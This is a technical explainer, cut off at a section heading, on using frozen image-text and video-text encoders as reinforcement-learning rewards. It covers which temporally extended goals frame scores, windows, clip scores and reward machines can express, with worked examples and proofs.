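# Video-Language Rewards and Single-Frame Rewards for Goals That Extend over Time

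## Scoring an agent's behaviour by image or video similarity

A similarity reward is a training signal for a robot or simulated character, computed by comparing camera images of its behaviour with a goal. The goal can be a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a picture of the result, or a video of somebody doing the task. A neural network, pretrained on captioned pictures or videos, turns the camera images and the goal into lists of numbers, and the agent earns more reward the more similar the two lists are. A single-frame reward compares one image at a time with the goal, while a video-language reward compares a stretch of video, from a few frames to the complete attempt. One image is usually enough to judge whether a drawer is closed. It is much less obvious that one image is enough to judge walking, doing kitchen steps in the right order, or crossing a room without hitting anything.

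### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of its joints and of the objects around it. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. It picks its actions by a rule called its policy. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its sequence of states and actions is the trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode.

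That total is the return, and it usually carries a discount, so that early rewards count for more than late ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, an episode with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps contributes 0.84, so the agent does better by finishing sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count.

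In this standard set-up the reward is Markov, meaning that at each step it depends only on the current state and action. A reward computed from a stretch of video is not Markov unless the designer counts the recent images as part of the state.

Some agents practise inside a world model, a learned model that predicts how the agent's observations will change as it acts. In *GenRL* (2024), Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues train policies on trajectories that such a model simulates.

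### Why designers want rewards without hand-written code

Many of reinforcement learning's best-known successes came in settings where a reward was readily available, such as a win or a loss, a change in the game score, or the distance a simulated body has moved forward. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* that this scales badly to an agent with many goals, since every goal needs its own reward function. Even in a simulator, where the program can read every variable, it is hard to write code that checks whether an agent has built a house. In the real world the program has to work from observations, so even a reward for lifting an object requires a way to measure the object's height, as Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *RoboCLIP*.

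*MineDojo* (2022), a collection of tasks in the video game Minecraft, takes 1,042 task ideas from YouTube videos, such as "make an automated mining machine", and another 302 from the language model GPT-3. Writing and debugging a careful reward for each of these would be impractical.

People could judge an agent's attempts themselves, but reinforcement learning needs a great many judgements. Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, also warn that supervisors who cannot scrutinise every frame may be fooled by behaviour that looks right but fails at the task. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, argue for stating goals, because a goal is easier to provide than a full demonstration and takes less expertise than a detailed reward script, which an agent may also learn to exploit.

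*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes four families of methods for turning a stated goal into a reward with pretrained models: scoring behaviour with a pretrained model as it stands, learning a reward from the order of frames in demonstrations or from comparisons, training a large model to estimate progress, and generating a reward program from the goal. Similarity rewards are the simplest example of the first family. A model is *frozen* if its weights stay fixed while the agent learns, and its use is *zero-shot* if it scores a task without further training on that task.

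An encoder described as "zero-shot" may still have been trained on data from the agent's environment. *MineDojo* trains its encoder on Minecraft videos, then applies it zero-shot to task prompts. Baumli and colleagues use an off-the-shelf encoder with no further training on data from the environment.

### Putting pictures and words in one space

An image-text encoder lets a computer compare a picture with a sentence by converting both to the same form. It has one network for images and one for texts, and each outputs an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet.

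Contrastive training adjusts the weights of both networks to raise the similarity of real image-text pairs and lower that of wrong ones. Each step takes a batch of N images and their N texts and computes the similarity of every image to every text. The resulting N × N table has N entries for real pairs and N² − N for wrong ones. For example, a batch of three captioned images, showing a dog, an open drawer and a kneeling man, gives three real pairs and six wrong ones, such as the dog with the drawer's caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gave more than a billion wrong pairs per step.

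The measure in that table is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals their dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up) divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose the sentence "the drawer is closed" has the embedding (3, 4) and an image of a closed drawer has the embedding (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. An unrelated image might have the embedding (4, −3). Its dot product with the sentence embedding is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. Similarity always lies between −1 and 1, and doubling a vector doesn't change it because it depends only on direction. Real embeddings have far more than two entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

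A video-text encoder applies the idea to short videos. MineCLIP, the encoder in *MineDojo*, learned from 640,000 pairs of 16-second Minecraft snippets and the words spoken during them. Researchers have also used or tested S3D, ViCLIP and InternVideo2 for rewards. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe both image and video encoders as having a vision network that takes k frames and returns one vector, where k is 1 for images and typically 4, 8 or 16 for video.

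### The frame score

Now the reward can be written down. Let oₜ be the camera image at step t, I the image network, T the text network and l the text of the goal. The frame score for a text goal is

R(oₜ) = cos(I(oₜ), T(l))

This is the basic reward that Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) propose in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. If the goal is an image g, the image network embeds both sides:

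R(oₜ) = cos(I(oₜ), I(g))

The program embeds the goal once, because the goal does not change during training. It then embeds the camera images from the episode, computes the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and the goal's, and passes the results to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm in place of a hand-written reward.

Zhang and colleagues observe that a goal described in language is easy to supply but tends to leave physical details open, while a goal image fixes those details but can be sensitive to viewpoint, scene layout and the look of the objects. A goal image from the agent's own scene also requires somebody to do the task first, so Cui and colleagues consider pictures from the internet and hand sketches as well.

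No particular value of the raw cosine means "goal achieved", because contrastive training only teaches the model to score the right caption above the wrong ones in its batch. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat such scores as a rough semantic guide that often needs further processing before it can serve as a reward.

Baumli and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of the current image to the true goal and to a fixed list of other goals. They divide each similarity by a constant τ, exponentiate the results, and take the true goal's share of the total. The reward is 1 if that share exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the true goal has a similarity of 0.30, two other goals have 0.25 and 0.20, and τ = 0.05, then the three terms are e⁶, e⁵ and e⁴, and the true goal's share is about 0.67. With β = 0.5 the reward would be 1, even though the similarities differ by at most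 0.1.

Rocamonde and colleagues offer an optional correction that uses one extra sentence, a baseline describing the scene without the goal. If the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The embeddings of the two sentences define a line, and the method moves the image's embedding part of the way onto it. This discards variation unrelated to the difference between the sentences, though it may also discard some relevant information.

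Cui and colleagues also try comparing changes. They subtract the embedding of the episode's first image from that of the current one, do the same for a pair of goal images (a closed microwave and an open one), and compare the two differences. The score then depends on the starting image as well as the current one, but still not on anything in between.

### Every frame, a sliding window, or once at the end

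A designer has to decide how much of the episode each score covers and when the agent receives it. Three arrangements are common.

The agent can receive a frame score at every step, so a movement that brings its body closer to the goal immediately raises its reward. Because the rewards add up, an agent that kneels early and stays down receives more than one that touches the ground briefly. Rocamonde and colleagues use CLIP in this way.

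The program can instead keep a sliding window of recent frames and score them together. This score, the similarity between a single embedding of the frames and the goal, is called a *clip score*. In *MineDojo*, the window holds the agent's latest 16 frames, and each step adds the newest frame and drops the oldest. The agent still gets a reward at every step, and the reward can now depend on change between frames. But frames older than the window no longer affect it. Mazzaglia and colleagues, whose encoder takes 8 frames, describe a simulated figure that is lying on the ground and has to run. Just getting up may take longer than those 8 frames cover.

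The remaining option is to score the whole episode as one clip and give a reward only at the end, as Sontakke and colleagues do with either a text or a demonstration video as the goal. The score then takes in both the beginning and the end of the attempt, but the feedback is sparse. After a hundred actions the agent receives a single number, and it needs many episodes to work out which actions contributed to it. Zhang and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which longer context gives better evidence about time but is harder to use while the task is still running.

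A reward given late can still be insensitive to the agent's path. A program could withhold all reward until the last step and then score only the last frame, so how the agent reached that frame would not affect the reward.

### Five kinds of goal

How much the choice between image and video similarity matters depends on the goal. Whether an *end-state goal* is met depends on a single state. If the goal is a closed drawer, it doesn't matter who closed it, how fast, or after how many failed pushes. Kneeling is also an end-state goal, because a single moment is enough to determine whether a body is kneeling.

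A *motion goal*, such as walking, running or turning left, concerns change over a few moments. A person walks down a hallway by moving from one posture to the next.

With a *process goal*, it matters how a result comes about. In an example from Wybitul and colleagues, someone heats an apple by putting it in a microwave, turning the microwave on, waiting, and taking the apple out. Their dataset also has videos in which food goes into a microwave that stays off. The food may look exactly the same at the end in both cases.

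An *ordered-subtask goal* requires several steps in a given order. In another of their examples, someone puts a fork in the sink, turns the water on and then picks the fork up. Another person could pick the fork up from the sink, put it back and then turn the water on. Both perform the same three actions, but only the first ends up holding the fork.

A *path constraint* is a condition on the whole trajectory, such as fetching the spoon without ever touching the bowl. A single touch violates it, even if the spoon arrives safely and the bowl ends up exactly where it started.

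The boundaries between these kinds of goal are not sharp. "Heat the apple" becomes an end-state goal if a thermometer in the picture shows the apple's temperature, and an everyday request can easily combine an order of steps with a constraint on the path. Still, a score has to register something different for each kind, so distinguishing them helps to identify where single images stop being enough. Rocamonde and colleagues restricted their experiments to goals that a single state settles, and suggested encoding videos instead of images to go beyond them. Video input may be necessary for this but not sufficient, since Wybitul and colleagues remark that earlier systems with access to a whole trajectory still judged only whether a particular outcome had occurred. This leaves the questions of which of these goals no frame score can express in principle, and whether existing pretrained video-text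 encoders can express them in practice.

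## Theory: which goals a frame score cannot express

A score cannot express a goal if two episodes get the same total reward but only one of them meets the goal. Maximizing the reward then does not favor the successful episode. A proof of this kind depends only on how the program combines the scores, so it holds however good the encoder is. Below, f(x) is the frame score of an image x for a fixed goal.

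### Ties between good and bad episodes

The simplest program scores only the last image. An episode with the images o₀, o₁, …, oₙ earns f(oₙ), so any two episodes that end in the same image receive the same score. If a heated apple and a cold one look identical, an episode in which the microwave ran scores the same as one in which it stayed off.

Adding up the frame scores brings in the rest of the episode:

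R = f(o₀) + f(o₁) + … + f(oₙ)

Now group the terms by image. If c(x) is the number of times that image x occurs in the episode, then

R = Σ c(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over the distinct images. The time steps have dropped out of the formula. The undiscounted sum depends only on which images occur and how often, which makes it order-blind. It ties "A then B" with "B then A" whenever both orders produce the same images. The average, the highest and the lowest frame score of an episode are order-blind too.

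Summing the frame scores is still better than scoring only the last image. Only one of the two microwave attempts includes a lit microwave with an apple inside, so their totals can differ.

A sliding window of k frames can register order, but only between events close enough to share a window. Take k = 3, and write I for an idle frame, R for a press of a red button and G for a press of a green one. Compare these two episodes:

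I I R I I G I I

I I G I I R I I

The red-first episode contains the windows IIR, IRI, RII, IIG, IGI and GII. The green-first episode contains the same six windows in another order. Any scorer that reads three frames at a time therefore gives both episodes the same undiscounted total, even if it is sensitive to order within a window. The construction works for any window length k if there are k − 1 idle frames before, between and after the two presses, so that no window contains both. *MineDojo* uses a 16-frame window, which cannot contain two events 16 or more frames apart. Keeping only every fourth frame would make the window cover four times as much time, but a quick press might then fall between two sampled frames.

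A clip score over the whole episode can in principle avoid all of these ties, because it can be any function of the ordered images. But if the encoder only averages its frame embeddings, two episodes with the same frames in a different order still get the same score.

### A worked example: red, then green

Suppose a robot arm faces a red and a green button that spring back when released, and the goal is "press red, then green". Against this sentence, the image-text encoder scores an image of the idle arm at 0.20, the arm pressing red at 0.30 and the arm pressing green at 0.26. The numbers are invented, but a narrow spread like this is typical of raw cosine scores. Three five-frame episodes earn the following rewards.

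| Episode | Plain sum | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| idle, red, idle, green, idle | 1.16 | 0.953 |
| idle, green, idle, red, idle | 1.16 | 0.946 |
| idle, red, red, red, red | 1.40 | 1.129 |

The plain sum ties the two orders, as it must. Discounting breaks the tie in favour of red first, which happens to be correct, but for a reason unrelated to the request. The gap between the two orders is

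(0.30 − 0.26) × (0.9 − 0.9³) = 0.04 × 0.171 ≈ 0.007

and it comes entirely from collecting the higher-scoring image earlier. If the designer asks for "press green, then red" and the three frame scores stay as they are, red first still wins. A text encoder could of course react to the changed wording and give the higher score to whichever button comes first in the sentence. Discounting would then favour the right order, though an agent that simply held down that button would earn more still.

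Holding red scores higher than both sequences in the table, with or without a discount. It never completes the task, but each of its frames looks more like the goal than an idle arm does. An agent that learns this kind of solution freezes in a pose.

Better scores would not solve the problem. Suppose the buttons cannot be held, so the agent gets exactly two presses, at steps 1 and 3, with idle frames around them. Apart from the idle frames, which contribute the same amount every time, the return is

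γ f(first press) + γ³ f(second press)

Red-green beats green-green only if f(red) is larger than f(green), and it beats red-red only if f(green) is larger than f(red). These conditions contradict each other, so no frame score makes "red, then green" the single best behaviour here, at any discount factor above zero.

### Missing from the image or missing from the present

Frame scores also fail on running, but for a different reason, and the repair is different too.

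A photograph of a runner in mid-stride could equally show somebody balancing in that pose, because a photograph does not record speed. A simulator's full physical state includes the speed of every joint, so a programmer can write an ordinary Markov reward for running, such as the forward speed of the torso. The problem with a single image is partial observability, which means that the agent's observation leaves out part of the current state. A second image taken a moment later usually supplies the missing part. If the torso is at 2.00 metres in one image and at 2.30 metres a tenth of a second later, it is moving at 3 metres per second. A short window of frames is therefore the right tool, in principle, for motion goals.

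In the button task, once the arm has pressed red and returned to rest, everything in the scene can have the same position and speed as it would after a press of green. Extra cameras and joint sensors would not help, because the reward depends on a past press that the present state does not record. *DeepDFA* (2026), a method for building rules about time into neural networks, draws a related distinction between decision processes that are non-Markov in their rewards, in their transitions (how the state changes), or in both. The button task is non-Markov only in its rewards, since the current state and action are enough to predict the next state. If a designer treats single images as the state, running is non-Markov in both, because the runner's next position depends on speed, which a single image does not show.

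Scoring the whole video lets the reward depend on history, but the policy also needs some memory of its own. Suppose the agent gets a flawless reward at the end of each episode but chooses its actions from the current image alone. Whenever the arm is idle, the policy's choice cannot depend on whether the arm has already pressed red. If it presses red with probability p and green otherwise, two presses come out in the right order with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

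### Limits that hold for every Markov reward

A frame score is a special case of a Markov reward, because the image depends on the current state and the score depends on the image. If no Markov reward can express a goal, then no frame score can either, even one that uses images from every available camera.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that such goals exist. They fix an environment with finitely many states and actions, treat the discount factor as part of it, and consider three things a designer might mean by a task:

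- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set must earn a higher expected return than every policy outside it. In the stricter version, all the acceptable policies must also earn the same.
- A partial ordering of policies. The designer ranks some policies above others and may leave some pairs unranked. Expected returns must agree with the ranking.
- A partial ordering of trajectories. The designer ranks whole courses of events, for instance reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least a subgoal within twenty. The return of each trajectory must agree with the ranking.

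They prove that for each of these task types, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function can express.

One of their counterexamples needs only two states. The agent chooses action a or b in state s₀, and then a or b again in state s₁. The task is to use each action exactly once, so the trajectories ab and ba are good while aa and bb are bad. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the four returns are

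ab: R(s₀, a) + γR(s₁, b)

ba: R(s₀, b) + γR(s₁, a)

aa: R(s₀, a) + γR(s₁, a)

bb: R(s₀, b) + γR(s₁, b)

The two good returns, for ab and ba, have the same sum as the two bad returns, for aa and bb, because both sums contain the same four terms. If ab and ba each earned more than aa and bb, the good sum would have to be larger. So no reward function can rank both good sequences above both bad ones, whatever the value of γ. The reward function here has more information than the button images gave, since s₀ and s₁ identify which choice is being made, but it still cannot make the value of one choice depend on the other.

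The counting argument for frame scores is one case of a general fact that Abel and colleagues use in their proofs. A policy's expected return is Σ R(s, a) ρ(s, a), where ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Two policies with the same ρ therefore have the same expected return for any reward function R.

The theorem establishes only that inexpressible tasks exist, not how common they are. To investigate this, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of some small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This makes it hard to dismiss inexpressible tasks as corner cases, but the experiment gives no failure rate for real robots, because random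 sets of policies differ from real tasks such as household chores. Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function in polynomial time when one exists and the environment is finite and fully known.

The answer also depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, observe that if a task is just one stationary deterministic policy, a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state, then some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They prefer to require that the reward rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy and the reward has to guide the choice among imperfect ones. The easier standard doesn't help with the buttons, because the robot has to leave the same idle state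 once for red and once for green, and no stationary deterministic policy does that.

### Constraints and abilities

Path constraints pose a related difficulty. Skalse and Abate examine the objective of maximizing one reward on condition that another reaches a threshold. They prove that no single Markov reward ranks policies this way, except in degenerate cases.

A sum of frame scores can fail to enforce "fetch the spoon without touching the bowl". Suppose an image of the empty hand scores 0.20, an image of the hand holding the spoon 0.30, and an image of the hand brushing the bowl 0.05. A shortcut that brushes the bowl for one frame loses 0.15, but if it gets the spoon into the hand three frames sooner, it gains 3 × 0.10 = 0.30, so the agent takes it. The sum lets higher scores in other frames make up for a touch, although the instruction forbids touching the bowl at all. A hand-written penalty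 of −100 would deter the agent, but a cosine score cannot go below −1. The designer could also end the episode at the first touch, which works as long as the lost frames are worth more than the shortcut.

Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal, which they call modal. A modal task concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can obey this instruction without ever going back, as long as it always could. Formally, a modal reward depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state.

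Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks the policies exactly as the modal reward does. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward is vacuous, meaning that it never depends on the transition function in a way that matters. To build the ordinary reward for a given environment, the designer would have to list all the states from which the start is reachable. They object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments nobody has mapped.

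Switching from images to video does not help a score express modal goals, which depend on what the robot could do. Suppose two robots each walk through a door, and only one of the doors locks behind them. If neither robot tries to go back, the two videos can be identical, and a clip score must then rate them equally, however long the clips are. Only a visible sign, such as a missing handle, or prior knowledge of the building could tell the two cases apart.

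### Memory as a repair

For ordered subtasks the repair is much cheaper than scoring the whole history. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, start from a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for some. They write such rewards as formulas in a temporal logic of the past, which adds operators like "previously" (one step ago), "once" (now or at some earlier time), "always" and "since" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". In this notation the button goal is

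green and previously (once red)

The formula is true at any step where the arm presses green and has pressed red at an earlier step. Bacchus and colleagues also anticipated the agent that holds the red button. They note that rewarding every step at which a goal is satisfied encourages the agent to stay in that state, and they offer formulas that give the reward only the first time, or at most once every k steps.

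Their main result is an algorithm that converts such a problem into an ordinary Markov one. It adds a label to each state that records only the history needed to evaluate the formulas, and standard methods then work on the labelled states. One bit is enough for "once red", but other formulas require many more labels. To determine whether a condition held exactly n steps ago, the label must record whether it held at each of the last n steps, which gives 2ⁿ possible labels.

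Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, put the memory into a small automaton, an idea they had first proposed in 2018. A reward machine runs alongside the environment and has

- a finite set U of machine states, with an initial state u₀,
- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode,
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the events of the latest step and returns the next machine state,
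- a reward function δᵣ, which in the simple version takes the same inputs and returns a number.

A separate labelling function maps each step to the events that occur in it. For the button task, the events are "red" and "green", and two working states are enough.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: red still to come | red | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: red still to come | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
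| u₁: green still to come | green | done | 1 |
| u₁: green still to come | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The episode idle-red-idle-green moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ at the red press and to "done" at the green press, for a reward of 1, or 0.9³ = 0.729 after discounting. In the reverse order, the early green press leaves the machine in u₀, the red press moves it to u₁, and the episode ends with no reward. Holding red also gives no reward. The designer still has to decide whether an early green press should make the episode fail. In this machine it has no effect, so green-red-green would succeed; a stricter machine would move from u₀ to a failing terminal state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use such states for path constraints. In their running example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations, and stepping on a decoration ends the episode without reward.

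The reward is now Markov again over pairs of an environment state and a machine state. The policy therefore has to receive the machine state as an input, which also solves its memory problem. When the environment is idle, the policy presses red in u₀ and green in u₁. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as just enough memory to make a non-Markovian reward Markovian. Because the agent has access to the machine's rules, it can also use a premature press of green to learn about u₁, where the same press would have earned the reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a simple learning algorithm that reuses experience in this way still converges to an optimal policy, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

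A finite machine can tell histories apart only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. It can express a two-step order or "press green three times," but not "press green as often as you pressed red," because that requires counting without bound. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) surveys extensions that add counters or a stack for such goals. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating objectives and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. Reward machines and linear temporal logic, for example, can each express some task that the other cannot.

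The labelling function does not need video. An image scorer could supply the events, for instance by comparing each frame with "the arm is pressing the red button" and applying a threshold. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the machine from a task description and a vision-language model to label the images, while the machine keeps track of the order. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier rewards based on vision-language models in grid navigation, robotic manipulation and 3D object collection. Failure on ordered subtasks is therefore not by itself an argument for video encoders, because single images can be good enough evidence for each step if another component keeps track of the steps.

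Labelling errors accumulate. If a labeller falsely detects a red press in 1% of idle frames, and its errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false detection in 200 idle frames is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A false detection moves the machine to u₁, where it rewards a green press even if red was never pressed. Parac and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of tracking a single state, which requires an estimate of how often the labeller errs.

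### Can traces and physics do the work of memory?

A defender of single images could reasonably object that the button example is artificial, because the buttons spring back and leave no mark. Real processes often leave visible changes that a single image can show. A fried egg, for example, looks different from a raw one. Physics also makes many of the wrong orders impossible. Food cannot get into a closed microwave, so an image of the apple inside implies that the door was open earlier.

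The reply is formally sound. If every state can be reached by only one path, each state determines its whole history, and a reward on the final state can express any preference about the path. Skalse and Abate mention a tree-shaped environment of this kind as a case where one of their impossibility results does not apply. A state that records only part of the history can also be enough. Suppose pressing the red button turns on a lamp that stays lit, so that the lamp stores the same single bit as the reward machine. An image of the arm pressing green under a lit lamp can then occur only after red has been pressed, so a frame score that is high only for that image expresses the order.

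The fork and sink from the ViSTa dataset show how far this goes. Let the robot start with the fork in its hand and the water off, and ask it to put the fork in the sink, turn the water on and pick the fork up. Three actions have six orders, but the robot cannot pick up a fork it is already holding, so only three orders are possible:

- put down, water on, pick up (the request),
- water on, put down, pick up,
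- put down, pick up, water on.

All three orders end with the fork in the hand and the water running, so a score on the last frame is the same for all of them. But only the requested order passes through both "fork in sink, water off" and "fork in sink, water on". If those two images score 1 each, all others score 0, and each stage lasts one frame, the requested order earns 2 and the other two earn 1 each. Because the order of actions changes which images occur here, even a sum that ignores frame order can detect it.

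But a robot that leaves the fork under the running water for ten frames earns more than one that finishes the job. The designer also chose those two scores by hand, and an image-text encoder might not score the two intermediate images highest.

Traces have to be visible to the camera and last until the program scores them. A hot apple that looks cold fails the first requirement. Traces also have to be hard to produce in any other way. An image of an apple in a microwave is good evidence that the robot opened the door, unless the door was already open when the episode started. Skalse and Abate raise the same problem with their tree-shaped case. The designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to build the reward, and the reward would no longer encourage the same behaviour in a different environment. Some path constraints leave no trace at all, as when the robot puts the bowl back exactly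 where it was.

Parac and colleagues use physics to support the memory rather than replace it. They describe the environment's physical constraints to the language model that writes the machine, so the machine counts a drawer as open only after it has been unlocked. This prevents a mistaken "drawer open" label from triggering the final reward too early.

The reply therefore works for goals whose history leaves visible traces in the scene, which are probably common in a kitchen, but not for reversible actions, hidden results or rules about the path. The table sorts the kinds of goal on this basis and shows what each scorer can express in principle, assuming an encoder that registers everything visible in the frames it receives.

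| Goal | Last frame only | Sum of frame scores | Sliding window of k frames | Clip score of the whole episode | Reward machine with single-image labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state goal | Yes | Yes, but it also pays for staying | Yes, but it also pays for staying | Yes | Yes |
| Motion goal | No | No | Yes, if the motion fits in k frames | Yes | Only as a sequence of poses |
| Process goal | Only if the result shows the process | Only if some frame shows the process | Only if some window shows the process | Yes | Yes, if each stage is visible |
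| Ordered-subtask goal | Only if the result shows the order | Only if the order changes which frames occur | Also for steps fewer than k frames apart | Yes, unless the encoder is order-blind | Yes, if each step is visible |
| Path constraint | Only if a violation leaves a mark | As a cost, not as a strict rule | As a cost, not as a strict rule | Yes | Yes, if violations are visible |
| Modal goal, such as keeping a way back | Not across environments | Not across environments | Not across environments | Not across environments | Not across environments |

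## How video-text encoders turn an episode into a score

A video-text encoder receives only some of the episode's frames and compresses them into one vector. It can lose information about time at several points in this process, so the clip score may not express every goal that the video shows.

### From 128 images to one number

RoboCLIP's reward is a good example because it has few parts. Sontakke and colleagues save the 128 camera images of an episode in a buffer. Their encoder, S3D, was trained on 32-frame clips, so the program keeps 32 of the images. It crops each to its central 250 × 250 pixels and passes them to S3D as a short video. S3D returns one vector, zᵛ.

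The goal goes through the same encoder. S3D's text network handles a sentence such as "robot closing green drawer", and its video network handles a demonstration video after the same preparation. Either way the result is a vector zᵈ. The reward at step t is

r(t) = zᵈ · zᵛ if t = T, and r(t) = 0 otherwise

where T is the last step of the episode.

This is a plain dot product. Unlike a cosine, it isn't divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so the length of the video's vector affects the score as well as its direction. Suppose the goal has the embedding (3, 4). A video at (4, 3) earns 24 and a video at (10, 0) earns 30, although their cosines with the goal are 0.96 and 0.60. The dot product is still a natural choice because S3D was trained with it. In *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019) trained S3D to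 give high dot products to matching pairs of clips and narrations from HowTo100M, a collection of instructional YouTube videos. Sontakke and colleagues do not cite that work, but they describe an S3D trained on the same videos with the same clip length, so it is very probably the same encoder.

RoboCLIP's policy acts on the simulator's state, and the images serve only to compute the reward. For the red-then-green task, that state would have to include a record of past presses, even if the score were accurate.

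### Events between the sampled frames

Keeping 32 of 128 frames means keeping one in 4. An encoder that takes 8 frames, as ViCLIP does and as InternVideo2 does in GenRL, would keep one in 16 of the same episode. Anything that happens entirely between two kept frames does not affect the score.

If the program keeps every s-th frame, an event that lasts L steps and begins at a random moment appears in at least one kept frame with probability L/s (or 1, if L is larger than s). A button press that lasts 4 steps always appears if the program keeps one frame in 4, but only a quarter of the time if it keeps one in 16. At that lower rate, two such presses at unrelated moments both appear about one time in 16. An ordered-subtask goal requires both presses to appear, so in most successful episodes the frames given to the encoder would look as if the robot had skipped a subtask.

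One frame of an event may not be enough, because showing the direction of a movement takes at least two. To guarantee two frames, the movement must last 8 steps at the denser sampling rate and 32 at the sparser one. Skipped frames matter most for path constraints, because a single brief touch of the bowl is a violation. If the program always keeps the same time steps, an agent could learn to touch the bowl only between them.

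A window of consecutive frames has no gaps, but 8 consecutive frames cover only a sixteenth of the episode.

Sampling also changes the apparent speed of a movement. Miech and colleagues trained S3D on 32-frame clips at 10 frames per second, so each clip lasted 3.2 seconds. If a robot's control step takes 0.05 seconds, RoboCLIP's kept frames are 0.2 seconds apart, and S3D receives the motion at twice its real speed. *MineDojo* trains MineCLIP on 16 frames spread over 8 to 16 seconds of video, but then uses it to score the agent's latest 16 frames. If each of the agent's steps is one Minecraft tick (0.05 seconds), those frames cover only 0.8 seconds, and movements appear 10 to 20 times slower than in training. An encoder that has learned the normal speed of a chase or a sword swing could misjudge both.

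### Why averaging frames discards their order

The cheapest way to build a video-text encoder is to run an image encoder on every frame and average the results. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the frame embeddings and u the embedding of the goal. The clip's embedding is

v̄ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

and its dot product with the goal is

v̄ · u = (v₁ · u + v₂ · u + … + vₙ · u) / n

The clip score is therefore the mean of the frame scores, which is the same whatever order the frames are in. Using cosine similarity changes the score but doesn't make it depend on frame order, because it only divides by the lengths of v̄ and u, and neither length depends on that order.

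For example, let the frames have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the goal (0.6, 0.8). The two frame scores are 0.6 and 0.8. The average embedding is (0.5, 0.5), its dot product with the goal is 0.7, and its cosine with the goal is 0.99. Swapping the frames leaves all of these numbers unchanged. (The cosine is higher than either frame score, so averaging can flatter a clip whose frames each match a different part of the goal.)

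One of the two versions of MineCLIP in *MineDojo* averages the 16 frame embeddings, which the paper describes as fast but "agnostic to the temporal ordering". Two small layers follow the average, but they cannot restore the order because their only input is v̄. A sliding window does not help this version distinguish opposite movements. An episode of a drawer opening, played backwards, shows the drawer closing, but each full window still contains the same frames in reverse, so the undiscounted total over all full windows is the same.

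Nor is it enough to label the frames with their positions. Many networks add a position code, a vector pᵢ that marks the i-th place in the sequence. If the network averages immediately afterwards, the result is

((v₁ + p₁) + … + (vₙ + pₙ)) / n = v̄ + p̄

where p̄ is the average of the position codes. That average is the same for every clip, so the order has vanished again. The frames have to interact before the network averages them.

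### Where order can enter

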